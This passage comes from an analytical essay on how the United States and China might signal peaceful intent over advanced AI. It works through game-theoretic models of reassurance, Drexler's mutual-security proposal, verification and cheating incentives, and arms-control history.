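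Acharya and Ramsay present this endless chain of reasoning, which no real government works through, as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. When they let only one state speak, with a limited set of messages, talking changes nothing. They also identify conditions under which cooperation still fails when both states can speak, but they could not prove a general result. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an earlier model, by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, in which cheap talk greatly reduces the chance of an arms race. The uncertainty in that model is about each state's own preferences.

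Yoder and Haynes point out that states in Acharya and Ramsay's model can only use cheap talk, so the model does not refute Kydd's argument about costly signals. It does identify a different problem, which applies to AI because it is not settled whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A costly signal might convince Beijing that Washington has limited aims while leaving both governments unsure whether AI gives an advantage to the side that strikes first. They could reduce that uncertainty with a technical assessment that both accept and that each knows the other accepts. If the assessment showed that defence had the advantage, cooperation would be possible again.

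### Testing the game on people

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's game as a laboratory experiment at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. A computer paired the players at random and gave each the incentives of a security-seeking or an expansionist state. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was security-seeking, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2.

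In the second round, a security-seeking player earned $1 if both players cooperated, $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated, $0.33 if both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a partner who defected. An expansionist player earned $1 for defecting against a partner who cooperated and $0.67 if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and stated how confident they were.

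The main pattern matched Kydd's prediction that expansionist players would stop cooperating sooner than security-seeking ones as the stakes rose. Security-seeking players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at stakes of 0.2 and nearly 85 percent at stakes of 2. If half of all players were security-seeking, a cooperative move multiplied the odds of facing one by less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and by more than 5 at the highest. A cooperative move also increased players' trust more when the stakes were higher. Second-round cooperation between two security-seeking players was most common at intermediate stakes.

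Mutual cooperation was still much less common than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicted that pairs of security-seeking players would always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the rate peaked at just above 40 percent, when the stakes were 0.6. With high trust, it peaked at 54 percent, when the stakes were 1. Individual players were somewhat less cautious than these figures suggest, because one wary player is enough to prevent mutual cooperation. If each player cooperated independently 65 percent of the time, both would cooperate in about 42 percent of pairs.

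Conflict was more common when trust was low. When players had only a one-third chance of facing a security-seeking partner, 60 to 80 percent of security-seeking pairs ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes treat this as evidence against Kydd's view that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance. But they acknowledge that the range in which reassurance can work in Kydd's model narrows as trust falls, so more failures under low trust are unsurprising.

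Some players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. Security-seeking players defected 43 percent of the time when they would have done better to cooperate first. With high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, against $0.65 for defecting. Players who defected in such conditions also learned less from their partner's behaviour. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points for players who had cooperated. They correctly guessed their partner's type 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated.

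Risk aversion may explain part of this, but Yoder and Haynes think many of these players were assuming the worst. They conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. On that reading, worst-case thinking is a trait that only some leaders have, so the same gesture might succeed with one government and fail with its successor.

The results may not apply to governments. If officials are more rational than students, they should cooperate more often than the players did, and Yoder and Haynes accept that the low cooperation rates they found may not carry over. They are more confident about the direction of the effects. Players knew the exact payoffs and the exact probability of meeting a peaceful partner, while officials disagree about both. But unlike governments, players could not talk, inspect each other or build a reputation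 with a regular partner. A student who trusted the wrong person also lost less than a dollar or two, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a president would behave with a country's survival at stake.

### Reassurance after an alarm

In Kydd's game, the two states begin with a settled level of trust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov ask what happens when one of them has just seen something alarming and may have misread it. Their model has two groups, each either normal (it prefers peace if it feels safe enough) or bad (it always fights). In every period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. The older person remembers only whether an opponent seemed to fight in the previous encounter, and that memory is sometimes wrong. Before acting, the older person can give up some of their payoff to send a private message of reassurance.

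Sending a message must again require a sacrifice of the right size. If the sacrifice is too small, bad groups send the message too and it stops being persuasive, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. In between, normal people sometimes make the sacrifice to reassure the other side after an alarming experience, but never after a good one. Bad groups copy them just often enough to leave the receiver undecided between peace and conflict. With Kydd's payoffs, the receiver would then see a 50 percent chance that the sender will keep the peace. A message can therefore stop a war without coming close to proving good intent.

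Reassurance makes conflict between normal groups less likely to start, but doesn't shorten it once it has begun. Reassuring messages are private, so they leave no record that later members could learn from. A conflict ends only when someone mistakes an opponent's hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happened in one encounter out of ten, the average conflict would last ten periods.

A small chance that messages become public changes the outcome, because everyone can then see whether an attempt at reconciliation succeeded. A leaked success can lead to permanent peace, but a leaked failure can prolong conflict or lead to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public can be relied on to forgive after one visible success. Their advice conflicts with the usual reason for making assurances publicly, which is that a government can drop a private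 offer more easily than a public promise.

The model is relevant to AI because governments often have to rely on uncertain intelligence about a rival's systems. A government that receives a worrying report could send a private reassurance before reacting to it. But no evidence from real disputes supports the model. Its bad groups also always fight, whereas an expansionist state that behaved well for years while it gained strength would be a harder problem.

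Yoder and Haynes have since revised another of Kydd's assumptions, that a state's type is fixed. In *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025), a state's preferences can change in response to how its rival treats it. Peaceful states then have another reason to cooperate first, and may keep cooperating after an uncooperative reply in the hope of changing the other side. Two peaceful states can still come into conflict, including in ways that the older models miss. The model bears on the American policy of engagement with China, which supporters hoped would change Chinese aims. If preferences can change, a state's restraint is also harder to interpret, since a government might cooperate because it trusts its rival or because it hopes to reform it.

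Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* suggests that the ability to inflict limited harm can also help build trust. In their model, the option of inflicting moderate harm can prevent a larger conflict and make assurances more believable, although many analysts regard low-level conflict as destabilising. This is a reason not to assume that a limited ability to disrupt a rival's AI projects always undermines reassurance. Using that ability carelessly would still be risky, because a rival might not recognise an attack as limited.

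### Domestic policy as a first step

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023) argued in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' domestic choices may affect their reputations abroad as much as their past foreign policy does. Roseanne McManus and several coauthors have since applied the idea to trust between rivals. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they argue that domestic choices are often more useful than international gestures such as arms reductions, because they can reveal a state's international intentions without leaving it open to exploitation by a rival. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms inside the Soviet Union are the best-known example.

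A small change to Kydd's payoffs shows why this could work. Suppose the first-round choice is a domestic reform that security-seeking states want and expansionist states dislike. Let β be the share of the payoff that depends only on the state's own preferences. For that share, a security-seeking state gets 2 for adopting the reform and 1 for rejecting it, whatever its rival does. The rest of the payoff follows the original table.

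If the rival is certain to defect, a security-seeking state gets 2β − (1 − β), or 3β − 1, by adopting the reform and β by rejecting it. When β is above one half, adoption is therefore better even if the state has no trust in its rival, so there is no upper limit on the stakes of the first step. A β below one half still helps. At 10 percent trust, a β of one quarter raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.57.

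The lower limit stays at 2*t* because an expansionist state still loses α by adopting a policy it dislikes, and it could too easily copy a trivial reform. But a government no longer has to avoid too large a step, so it can make a large domestic change where it would not dare make an equally large cut in its forces.

The weak point is the assumption that an expansionist state would dislike the reform, because many domestic policies have little to do with foreign aims. If 70 percent of security-seeking states and 30 percent of expansionist ones would adopt a particular reform, adopting it would raise a rival's trust from 10 percent to only about 21 percent. Rosato's objection that domestic characteristics are a poor guide to intentions has some force here.

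Whether a state's domestic policies reassure another state also depends on what the other state is looking for. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that its leader, Park Chung-hee, might be a communist. His crackdown on communists and his economic reforms reassured them, although his government was authoritarian. They wanted evidence that Park shared their aims in the Cold War, and illiberal policies could provide it. Likewise, if a law gave the state more control over AI companies, Beijing might see it as responsible oversight while Washington might see it as preparation for military use.

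Domestic AI rules meant to prevent fraud, accidents and harm to children reveal almost nothing about a government's foreign policy. They bring most of their benefits whatever a rival does, so an expansionist government would want them too. The same is true of many testing requirements and of testing facilities.

Rules that an expansionist state would dislike are more informative. For example, a government could ban its armed forces from using AI for certain kinds of attack, or give independent inspectors access to its military projects. But these rules are also the easiest for a rival to exploit. A state that restricts its own military AI is worse off if its rival does not, so β is low and the original problem returns. The same is true of a law that substantially slows the development of advanced AI.

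The most useful domestic signals are probably those that bring clear benefits at home and would also hinder a secret military programme. For example, a law could require developers to report serious accidents publicly and let independent inspectors examine their most capable models, with no exemption for government work. Citizens would benefit from safer systems even if no other country passed a similar law. A government hoping to build a decisive military lead in secret would have good reason to oppose the law or add a national security exemption. Foreign analysts should therefore look closely at exemptions, since a strict law that applies only to commercial products is weak evidence about military aims.

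Reports published under such a law could still help a foreign rival improve its own systems, and inspectors could leak secrets. A later government could also repeal the law, although it would usually have to do so in public.

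## What a proposal that benefits both sides reveals about the proposer

A state that cuts its forces or opens its laboratories to inspectors gives something up to reassure a rival. A mutual-benefit proposal requires less sacrifice. It offers a joint arrangement that lowers the risk to both sides, so a security-seeking state can make it without weakening itself. But an expansionist state can make the same proposal if it would also gain from the arrangement.

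### Drexler's argument

In *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025), Drexler argues for treating a proposal that benefits both sides as a sign of good intent. He assumes that each great power will use advanced AI to pursue either defensive stability or domination, and gives illustrative values for each combination of their choices.

| | Rival seeks defensive stability | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
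| **State seeks defensive stability** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **State seeks domination** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | "±100?" for each |

The question mark is Drexler's, and stands for an arms race whose outcome neither side can predict. The argument about intentions then has four steps:

1. Mutual defence is feasible, because advanced AI could design and build defensive systems along with the means to check them.
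2. Mutual defence serves both sides, since each gets almost as much from it as from winning, without the risk of losing.
3. A proposal for mutual defence manifestly lowers the risk to both sides, and open technical analysis would let the recipient confirm this.
4. The proposal therefore lends credibility to the proposer's intentions.

Drexler thinks governments race because they wrongly believe the top-left box is out of reach. Military institutions built around winning are slow to change, and each side fears that the other would exploit any move towards cooperation. One state may therefore have to press the other into an arrangement that benefits both, which is why Drexler calls the approach coercive. Most of the pressure would come from warnings about the dangers of the race. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Drexler distinguishes warnings, which describe consequences the sender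 doesn't have to impose, from threats, which promise a punishment the sender may not want to carry out.

Whether engineers could build such defences is a separate question, so we can grant the first step for now. The second step needs more than working defences. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that two states may both be willing to give up expansion and still find no arrangement that satisfies them, for example if each feels safe only with a larger army than the other's. Likewise, if Washington and Beijing each felt safe only with the more capable AI, no arrangement would be worth 95 to both.

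The payoffs in Drexler's matrix also give both players the Prisoner's Dilemma preferences of expansionist states. If its rival cooperates by choosing defensive stability, a state gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If its rival seeks domination, doing the same gives it some chance of winning, while cooperating guarantees a loss. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. The temptation to exploit a cooperative rival is only 5 points, so a modest risk of getting caught could remove it. But a proposal from a player with these preferences could hardly show that it was a security-seeking state.

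### Why both kinds of state might make the same offer

If both types gain from an arrangement, both will propose it, so the proposal won't reveal which type made it. This is the main objection to Drexler's fourth step, and his own numbers show how serious it is.

Suppose a race ends with one side dominating the other, and that winning is worth 100 and losing −100. A state with a probability *p* of winning expects 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. That is more than the 95 it would get from the arrangement only if *p* is above 97.5 percent. Almost any state should therefore prefer the arrangement to the race, including one that would dominate its rival if it could do so safely.

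The result depends on the assumption that domination is worth only 5 points more than mutual security. Drexler, in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, had argued in 2024 that far greater resources could weaken the incentives for greed and conflict, because even a small share would be very large. *Coercive Cooperation* concedes in a footnote that the 5-point gap is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national territory. A state might also value domination highly because it would last. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might end in a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

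If a state values domination at 1,000 and everything else stays the same, it expects 1,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from a race. It now prefers the race whenever its chance of winning is above 17.7 percent.

Such a state could also sign the agreement and cheat. Suppose cheating is worth 1,000 if it goes undetected, because the state then dominates, and −100 if it is detected. If the probability of detection is *d*, the expected value of cheating is 1,000(1 − *d*) − 100*d*. This is less than the 95 that the state gets by complying only when *d* is above about 82 percent.

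| Value the state puts on domination | Chance of winning above which it prefers to race | Chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 290 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 17.7% | 82.3% |

The percentages in each row add up to 100 because racing and cheating are the same bet, in which a state either achieves domination or loses 100. A racing state wins the bet if it builds the decisive system first, and a cheating state wins if nobody catches it.

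These figures probably overstate how well the arrangement deters cheating, because they treat getting caught as equal to defeat. Exposure might only put both sides back into the race. A state that values domination at 1,000 and has an even chance of winning would expect 450 from that race. Since this is more than the 95 it would get from complying, no rate of detection would deter it from cheating.

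An expansionist state therefore has two reasons to propose joint security. It may expect to lose the race and sincerely prefer the arrangement, or it may expect to get away with cheating. *Bad-faith cooperation* (Spaniel and Poznansky, 2020) describes a related motive. In its model, hostile acts benefit a state but also reveal its preferences, and the target may then take countermeasures that limit the state's later gains. Antagonists therefore sometimes cooperate at first to hide what they want. The target is best placed to avoid early hostile acts when its countermeasures are moderately burdensome to carry out and moderately effective. This is likely because weak countermeasures would not deter the rival, while the target would use easy and powerful ones however the rival behaved.

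Both governments could have this motive. An expansionist Beijing might offer joint security hoping for looser chip controls, and an expansionist Washington might offer it to discourage Chinese sabotage while American companies finished their work.

A recipient can discourage a rival from feigning peaceful intent by keeping some precautions in place whatever the rival offers, a strategy Yoder describes as limited, unconditional containment. An expansionist state gains less by posing as peaceful if it will meet some opposition anyway. But a peaceful rival faces the same precautions and may take them as evidence that the recipient is hostile.

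Drexler's plan faces a further difficulty because it relies on defence, and expansionist states also choose defence when defence has the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that a peaceful state must then make large concessions to stand out, and that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons look different and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. Drexler hopes that AI will give defence a large advantage. That would make both sides safer, but a preference for defence would then be weaker evidence of peaceful aims.

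### Compatible interests without goodwill

Enemies often have military interests in common. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis called the claim that hostile states almost always do "the fundamental postulate of arms control". Even a very aggressive state has reason to avoid a war that starts only because each side fears a surprise attack. Jervis also noted that the enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas, which showed that each preferred a war without gas but not that they were friendly.

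A proposal to negotiate supports a similarly narrow conclusion. *Good Fear Bad Fear* (2023), a policy brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, urged European governments to draw Russia back into arms control while continuing to support Ukraine. It described negotiations as a signal of shared interests in strategic stability and security, but not of shared values or a general willingness to cooperate.

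The same reasoning applies to American restraint over AI. Patell and Guest argue that its purpose is to benefit the United States by making a very damaging preventive war less likely, in reply to critics who might call it an undue concession to adversaries. That is a good argument for restraint, but an expansionist government that feared the same war could make it too.

Drexler's claim about credibility is stronger if it means only that the proposer is serious about the offer. A state that would gain from an arrangement has a reason to carry it out, and the recipient can rely on that reason without assuming the state is kind. Warnings in Schelling's sense work in much the same way. People believe them because they follow from the speaker's interests.

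This kind of credibility lasts only as long as the interests behind it. Suppose a state values domination at 1,000 and losing the race at -100, and has a 10 percent chance of winning. Racing is worth 10 to it on average, so it prefers an arrangement worth 95. If a breakthrough raised its chance of winning to 30 percent, racing would be worth 230 and its preference would reverse, even though its aims had not changed and its original proposal had been sincere.

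A mutual-benefit proposal may show that two states have compatible interests without showing goodwill. Compatible interests, backed by inspections, may be enough to convince a government that its rival will keep to the arrangement. But the government needs to know more about its rival's aims before deciding whether to lower its guard in other areas.

### When a proposal does reveal intent

A proposal is good evidence of intent when an expansionist state would be worse off if the other side accepted it. The payoffs above suggest five conditions that make this more likely.

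To signal peaceful intent credibly, a state has to propose an arrangement that removes an option only an expansionist state wants. Shared research on preventing accidents doesn't do this, because a state planning to dominate its rival also wants to avoid accidents. A verified ban on AI systems designed to disable the other side's nuclear forces would come closer, because an expansionist state would lose a possible route to domination, while a security-seeking state would lose much less.

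Drexler's plan may leave that route open. *Coercive Cooperation* expects defence contractors, intelligence agencies and military laboratories to move from the arms race to building defensive systems, and argues that the overlap between the two kinds of work would ease the transition. But the overlap would also make it easier to switch back. An expansionist state could join the arrangement, keep its factories and AI models, and return to offensive work when its odds improved. Patell and Guest identify a similar gap in limits on AI systems themselves. A state could use AI to invent a new weapon, then use the weapon without further help from AI.

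The other side also has to be able to check compliance. Verification is usually valued for deterring cheating, but it also affects which states propose an agreement. An expansionist state that plans to cheat succeeds with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that inspectors catch it, while one that races wins with probability *p*. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, any expansionist state with less than an even chance of winning the race would rather propose the agreement and cheat. If they would catch 90 percent, cheating would succeed only 10 percent of the time, so the state would do better to comply, and only expansionist states with less than a 17.7 percent chance of winning the race would want the agreement. Stronger verification therefore makes a proposal better evidence of intent even before the first inspection.

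Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research institute, doubt that this would be enough. The institute argues that enthusiasts imagine hostile states will accept limits on capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and then keep to them. In its view, authoritarian opponents of the West typically violate restrictions once these become inconvenient. If that is right, the fact that such a state signed an agreement is weak evidence of its aims. But the same view also implies that a hostile state would avoid an agreement if it expected inspectors to catch its violations and its rival to respond forcefully.

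Thorough checks can also deter honest states, since they may expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control, and better technology may not remove it. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), tools such as small satellites and AI can help states monitor agreements, but the information they gather can also give a rival a military advantage. A security-seeking state might therefore decline to propose inspections strict enough to prove its good faith.

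A proposal is also more revealing if the proposer limits itself before the other side does. If an offer takes effect only when both sides sign, the proposer loses nothing when the rival refuses. Suppose an expansionist state would lose 50 if its rival accepted, but gains 5 from making the offer, perhaps because it looks reasonable or has a better excuse to arm. It should make the offer whenever it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 10 percent. Drexler's plan could increase that gain, because it treats the proposer's intensified military preparations as a natural response to rejection. A proposer that takes a first step alone gives something up even if the rival refuses. The step also leaves the proposer exposed, so its size has to fall within the range that Kydd's model describes.

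The limits need to take effect before power shifts. If a state expects a decisive lead in three years, a restriction that begins in five takes away nothing it cares about. States also tend to behave better while they are weak. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which showed little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. Some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, since cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. Its behaviour was consistent with either peaceful or hostile intent, and the United States hedged. A limit on AI would be more informative if it restricted a state while it still had a realistic path to domination but was not yet too strong to restrain.

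Finally, the recipient has to be able to judge the benefit without trusting the proposer. Suppose Washington offered Beijing a defensive system and assured it that the system could not support an attack. If only American engineers understood the design, Beijing would have to rely on that assurance. Drexler proposes open analysis, using AI to examine such systems more deeply and rigorously than human experts can. That could help, but a government would have little reason to trust an analysis produced by its rival's AI, so each side would need to reproduce the results with its own models and experts. Even then, the analysis would establish only that the arrangement was safe, not what the proposer's motives were.

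Bayes' rule shows how much difference these conditions could make. Suppose the recipient is 50 percent confident that the proposer is security-seeking, and believes that 80 percent of security-seeking states and 70 percent of expansionist states in the proposer's position would make a loosely worded offer. Receiving that offer would raise its confidence to only 53 percent. If stricter terms reduced the expansionist share to 20 percent without changing the security-seeking share, its confidence would rise to 80 percent. A recipient that began at 10 percent would reach 11 percent after the loose offer and 31 percent after the strict one.

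The example assumes, with good reason, that some security-seeking states would never make an offer. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misjudge an opponent's motives. Stricter terms could deter even more security-seeking states. If they cut the share of those states making the offer from 80 to 40 percent and left the expansionist share at 20 percent, the recipient's confidence would rise to only 67 percent instead of 80.

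### Does the recipient have to gain more?

Yoder sets a harder test, arguing that arms control agreements "must asymmetrically favor the receiver to be credible signals of compatibility". Otherwise, an expansionist state might sign to improve its relative position and exploit the receiver later. On this view, proposing an arrangement worth 95 to each side is very weak evidence of the proposer's peaceful intent.

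One reply is that equal limits already require a bigger sacrifice from the leading state, because it gives up a better chance of winning. The table below compares a security-seeking state, which values domination at 50, less than it values mutual security, with an expansionist state, which values domination at 1,000. For both, losing is worth −100 and a well-verified arrangement is worth 95.

| Proposer's chance of winning the race | Value of racing to a security-seeking state | Value of racing to an expansionist state | Who prefers the arrangement? |
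|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 670 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 50% | −25 | 450 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 30% | −55 | 230 | Only the security-seeking state |
| 10% | −85 | 10 | Both |

An expansionist leader with a 70 percent chance of winning would lose 575 by accepting the arrangement, while a security-seeking leader with the same chance would gain 90. Proposing it is therefore evidence that the leader seeks security, even though the terms are the same for both sides. A proposal from a state with only a 10 percent chance of winning doesn't distinguish the two types, because both would want to escape a race they expected to lose. Under strong verification, an offer from the leader should change a rival's beliefs more than an identical offer from a state that is far behind.

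The reply works only if the limits hurt the leader more than its rival, which depends on what "equal" means. Suppose one state has 100 units of military computing power and its rival has 40. A common ceiling of 50 would make the leader give up half its capacity and let the rival grow slightly. If each side instead cut its capacity by half, the leader would have 50 and the rival 20, so the leader would keep its advantage of two and a half to one. A freeze would preserve the same ratio without reducing the leader's existing capacity. An expansionist leader might reject the common ceiling but gladly propose a proportional cut or a freeze.

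States can also seek an advantage through their choice of which technology to limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) divides the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage. A state seeking advantage can demand stricter limits on its rival, or propose equal limits on a weapon that matters more to the rival. For example, a country with better AI software but fewer chips would gain from an equal cap on chips. Such a proposal may still serve peace if the state that gains the advantage is the less aggressive one, but an expansionist state would be willing to make it too.

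The naval treaties between the world wars show how mixed these motives can be. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 favoured defence in the Pacific by limiting battleships and fortified bases. But the United States and Britain insisted on a ratio of ten to six over Japan, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* counts this as a pursuit of advantage. At the London conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, while the United States held out for 60. A Japanese spokesman said the American position suggested that the United States wanted to keep the ability to attack. Both proposals would have limited both fleets, so the Japanese were judging American intentions by the ratio.

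Yoder's test is a useful warning about relative gains, but it is too strong as a general rule. By Yoder's own principle, how much a proposal reveals depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by making it. An arrangement could therefore benefit the proposer more than the recipient and still be informative, provided that an expansionist proposer would have done better without it. A proposer could also pass the test without revealing much about its aims, by giving the recipient the larger share of some minor benefit while keeping every means of attack.

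Drexler could also reply that relative gains matter only if one side can use them. If the arrangement produced defensive stability, a state that came out somewhat stronger would still be unable to attack successfully. This would answer Yoder's worry about exploitation by making an expansionist state's aims less dangerous, but it would not reveal those aims.

Asymmetric terms, under which the two sides accept different obligations, may still help states reach an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks argues that mutual interests alone can be insufficient and that the United States should seriously explore asymmetric deals. Such deals have the usual drawback as signals, because a security-seeking state will hesitate to accept terms that leave it weaker.

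### Speeches, offers and performance

A government can support joint security in a speech, offer terms that a rival could accept, or carry out those terms. These actions deserve different weight. A speech is cheap talk and gives the rival nothing to accept. Patell and Guest point out, however, that diplomacy provides relationships and channels that states can use to negotiate more costly commitments.

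An offer carries some risk for an expansionist state because the rival might accept it. That risk is real only if the offer has specific terms, comes from someone with the authority to sign, and stays open long enough for the rival to study it. If the proposer includes a condition it knows the rival can't accept, the proposal carries little more risk than a speech, however detailed the rest of it is.

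A state that bargains hard over the terms of its offer may still be sincere. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a basic trade-off, which it traces to Schelling, between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best possible deal. Security-seeking states face this trade-off too, and may hold out for better terms.

Drexler combines an offer with pressure, which makes the offer harder to interpret. The recipient has to decide whether the proposer wants mutual security or is using the prospect of an arms race to win concessions. To reduce this suspicion, Drexler suggests that the proposer avoid a visibly confrontational stance and welcome similar pressure from the other side. Welcoming pressure is more revealing, because a state seeking a one-sided advantage would not want its rival to propose terms of its own.

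A state's performance is usually the best evidence of its intent. The table below shows how a rival's confidence changes over all three stages, starting from 50 percent. The percentages are again illustrative, and those in the last row apply only to states that have already made the offer.

| What the state does | Share of security-seeking states that would do it | Share of expansionist states that would do it | Rival's confidence afterwards |
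|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech supporting joint security | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Makes an offer open to acceptance | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Carries out a costly first step | 90% | 30% | 77% |

Later compliance may reveal less than the first step. Suppose that an expansionist state entered the agreement because it expected to lose the race, and that inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations. Complying is worth 95 to the state and cheating 10, so it will comply as long as those numbers hold. Its inspection record will look the same as a security-seeking state's. After ten years of clean inspections, its rival will have been safer but may know little more about the state's aims than after the first year. If the inspections then became less reliable, or an AI breakthrough improved the state's chance of winning, the clean record would be a poor guide to what the state would do next.

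## What a refusal reveals about the refuser

Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that a state signals potential hostile intent if it "rejects mutual security despite understanding its feasibility". A refusal should worry the proposer less if peaceful states would often refuse the same offer.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is expansionist. It estimates that 90 percent of expansionist states would refuse its offer, but so would 60 percent of security-seeking ones. A refusal then raises the probability that the rival is expansionist to only 60 percent. If the government redesigns the offer so that only 20 percent of security-seeking states would refuse, while the rate for expansionist states stays at 90 percent, a refusal raises that probability to 82 percent. The second refusal is stronger evidence because a security-seeking state has fewer reasons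 to reject the redesigned offer.

An acceptance has to count as evidence too. Accepting the first offer would lower the government's belief that the rival is expansionist from 50 to 20 percent, and accepting the second would lower it to 11 percent. Officials who dismiss an acceptance as a trick are assuming that expansionist states accept about as often as peaceful ones. If so, the two kinds also refuse about equally often, and a refusal gives little reason for alarm.

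People find it difficult to interpret a rival's refusals and acceptances consistently. *The Peacock's Tale* (Blumstein, Atran and colleagues, 2012) describes correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute other people's harmful acts to their character and their helpful acts to circumstances. An official with this bias would attribute a refusal to the rival's aggressive nature and an acceptance to its weak economy.

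### Does the refuser understand the offer?

Drexler's claim applies only if the refuser understands that mutual security is feasible. Without this condition, the claim would be much weaker, because a government that thinks a defensive system won't work has an obvious reason to reject it. By Drexler's account, most governments are in this position today, and public discussion of defensive stability has been "almost invisible".

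The figures above show how much depends on this condition. Suppose security-seeking states refuse 20 percent of the time if they understand that the framework is feasible and always refuse if they don't, while expansionist states refuse 90 percent of the time either way.

| Chance that the rival understands | Share of security-seeking states that refuse | Belief that the rival is expansionist after a refusal |
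|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 82% |
| 90% | 28% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

The proposer can rarely confirm what its rival understands. The rival's own account is unreliable, because an expansionist state that wanted to keep racing would have good reason to claim that it doubted the technology. Its behaviour is better evidence. If its own engineers have reproduced the technical results, or it is paying for similar defences at home, it can't easily claim to doubt the technology.

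It may also be unclear whose understanding matters. Drexler expects some analysts and decision-makers in the rival's institutions to favour the cooperative outcome, which implies that others will not. A laboratory director may be convinced while the generals who advise the leader have never read the analysis.

Even a state that fully understands the technology may refuse a proposal because its armed forces resist the change or because it does not trust the proposer, and neither reason requires hostile aims.

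### Peaceful reasons for refusing

The most obvious peaceful reason to refuse is fear of cheating. The security-seeking state from the earlier payoffs values domination at 50, defeat at −100 and a working arrangement at 95. If it has an even chance of winning the race, racing is worth −25. Suppose it would be defeated if it joined and the proposer cheated. Joining is then better than racing only if it thinks the proposer is at least 38 percent likely to comply. If it has a 70 percent chance of winning, that threshold rises to 54 percent. A peaceful state in the lead could therefore refuse a rival's proposal even if it thought the rival was as likely to comply as to cheat.

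An honest state may also fear inspections. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the permitted models work, where the backup power is and which buildings an attacker would need to hit. A state that fears preventive attack has particular reason to hide these things. Secrecy about how little it has may also protect the weaker side.

A state that refuses a proposal may also have been offered terms that would keep it in second place. In 1946 the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Soviet negotiators faced a subtler version of this problem in the START nuclear talks of the 1980s and early 1990s. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) found that American negotiators shifted the balance in their own country's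 favour by appealing to strategic stability, which usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. But according to the paper, the American approach was to limit Soviet advantages, such as larger numbers, while leaving American strengths in high technology unconstrained. Those strengths included weapons for destroying an opponent's nuclear forces, which are particularly destabilising.

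This history gives a government good reason to suspect a trap when a technologically stronger rival proposes "stability". A Chinese official who is offered a framework for defensive stability in AI might reasonably ask which American advantages it would leave in place. The official could believe in the technology, want peace and still advise refusal.

Domestic opposition is harder for outsiders to see. A leader who wants to accept may lack the support of the armed forces, the legislature or the companies that would have to open their laboratories. In January 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages. The National Security Archive, an American research centre, cites an account by Andrei Grachev in which Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts by adopting a plan that Soviet officials had drafted. A leader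 less able to secure the military's support might have had to refuse a similar plan from Washington.

The American debate over the Nuclear Freeze shows how hard such resistance is to interpret. The Freeze campaign called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that President Ronald Reagan's administration lobbied Congress hard against a freeze, arguing that it would deal a devastating blow to national security. A Soviet analyst could have taken this as proof that Washington wanted superiority, but officials who sincerely feared falling behind would have fought the Freeze just as hard.

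A refusal, like a proposal, is easier to interpret in light of the state's position in the race. A state that expects to lose should accept a well-verified arrangement whatever its aims, so if it refuses, distrust or disbelief is a better explanation than a wish to dominate. A refusal from the likely winner is more worrying, because an expansionist state in that position would rather race. Drexler's inference is therefore stronger against the leader than against the side that is behind. However, the refuser acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be much more optimistic than the proposer's.

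### The same terms from a rival

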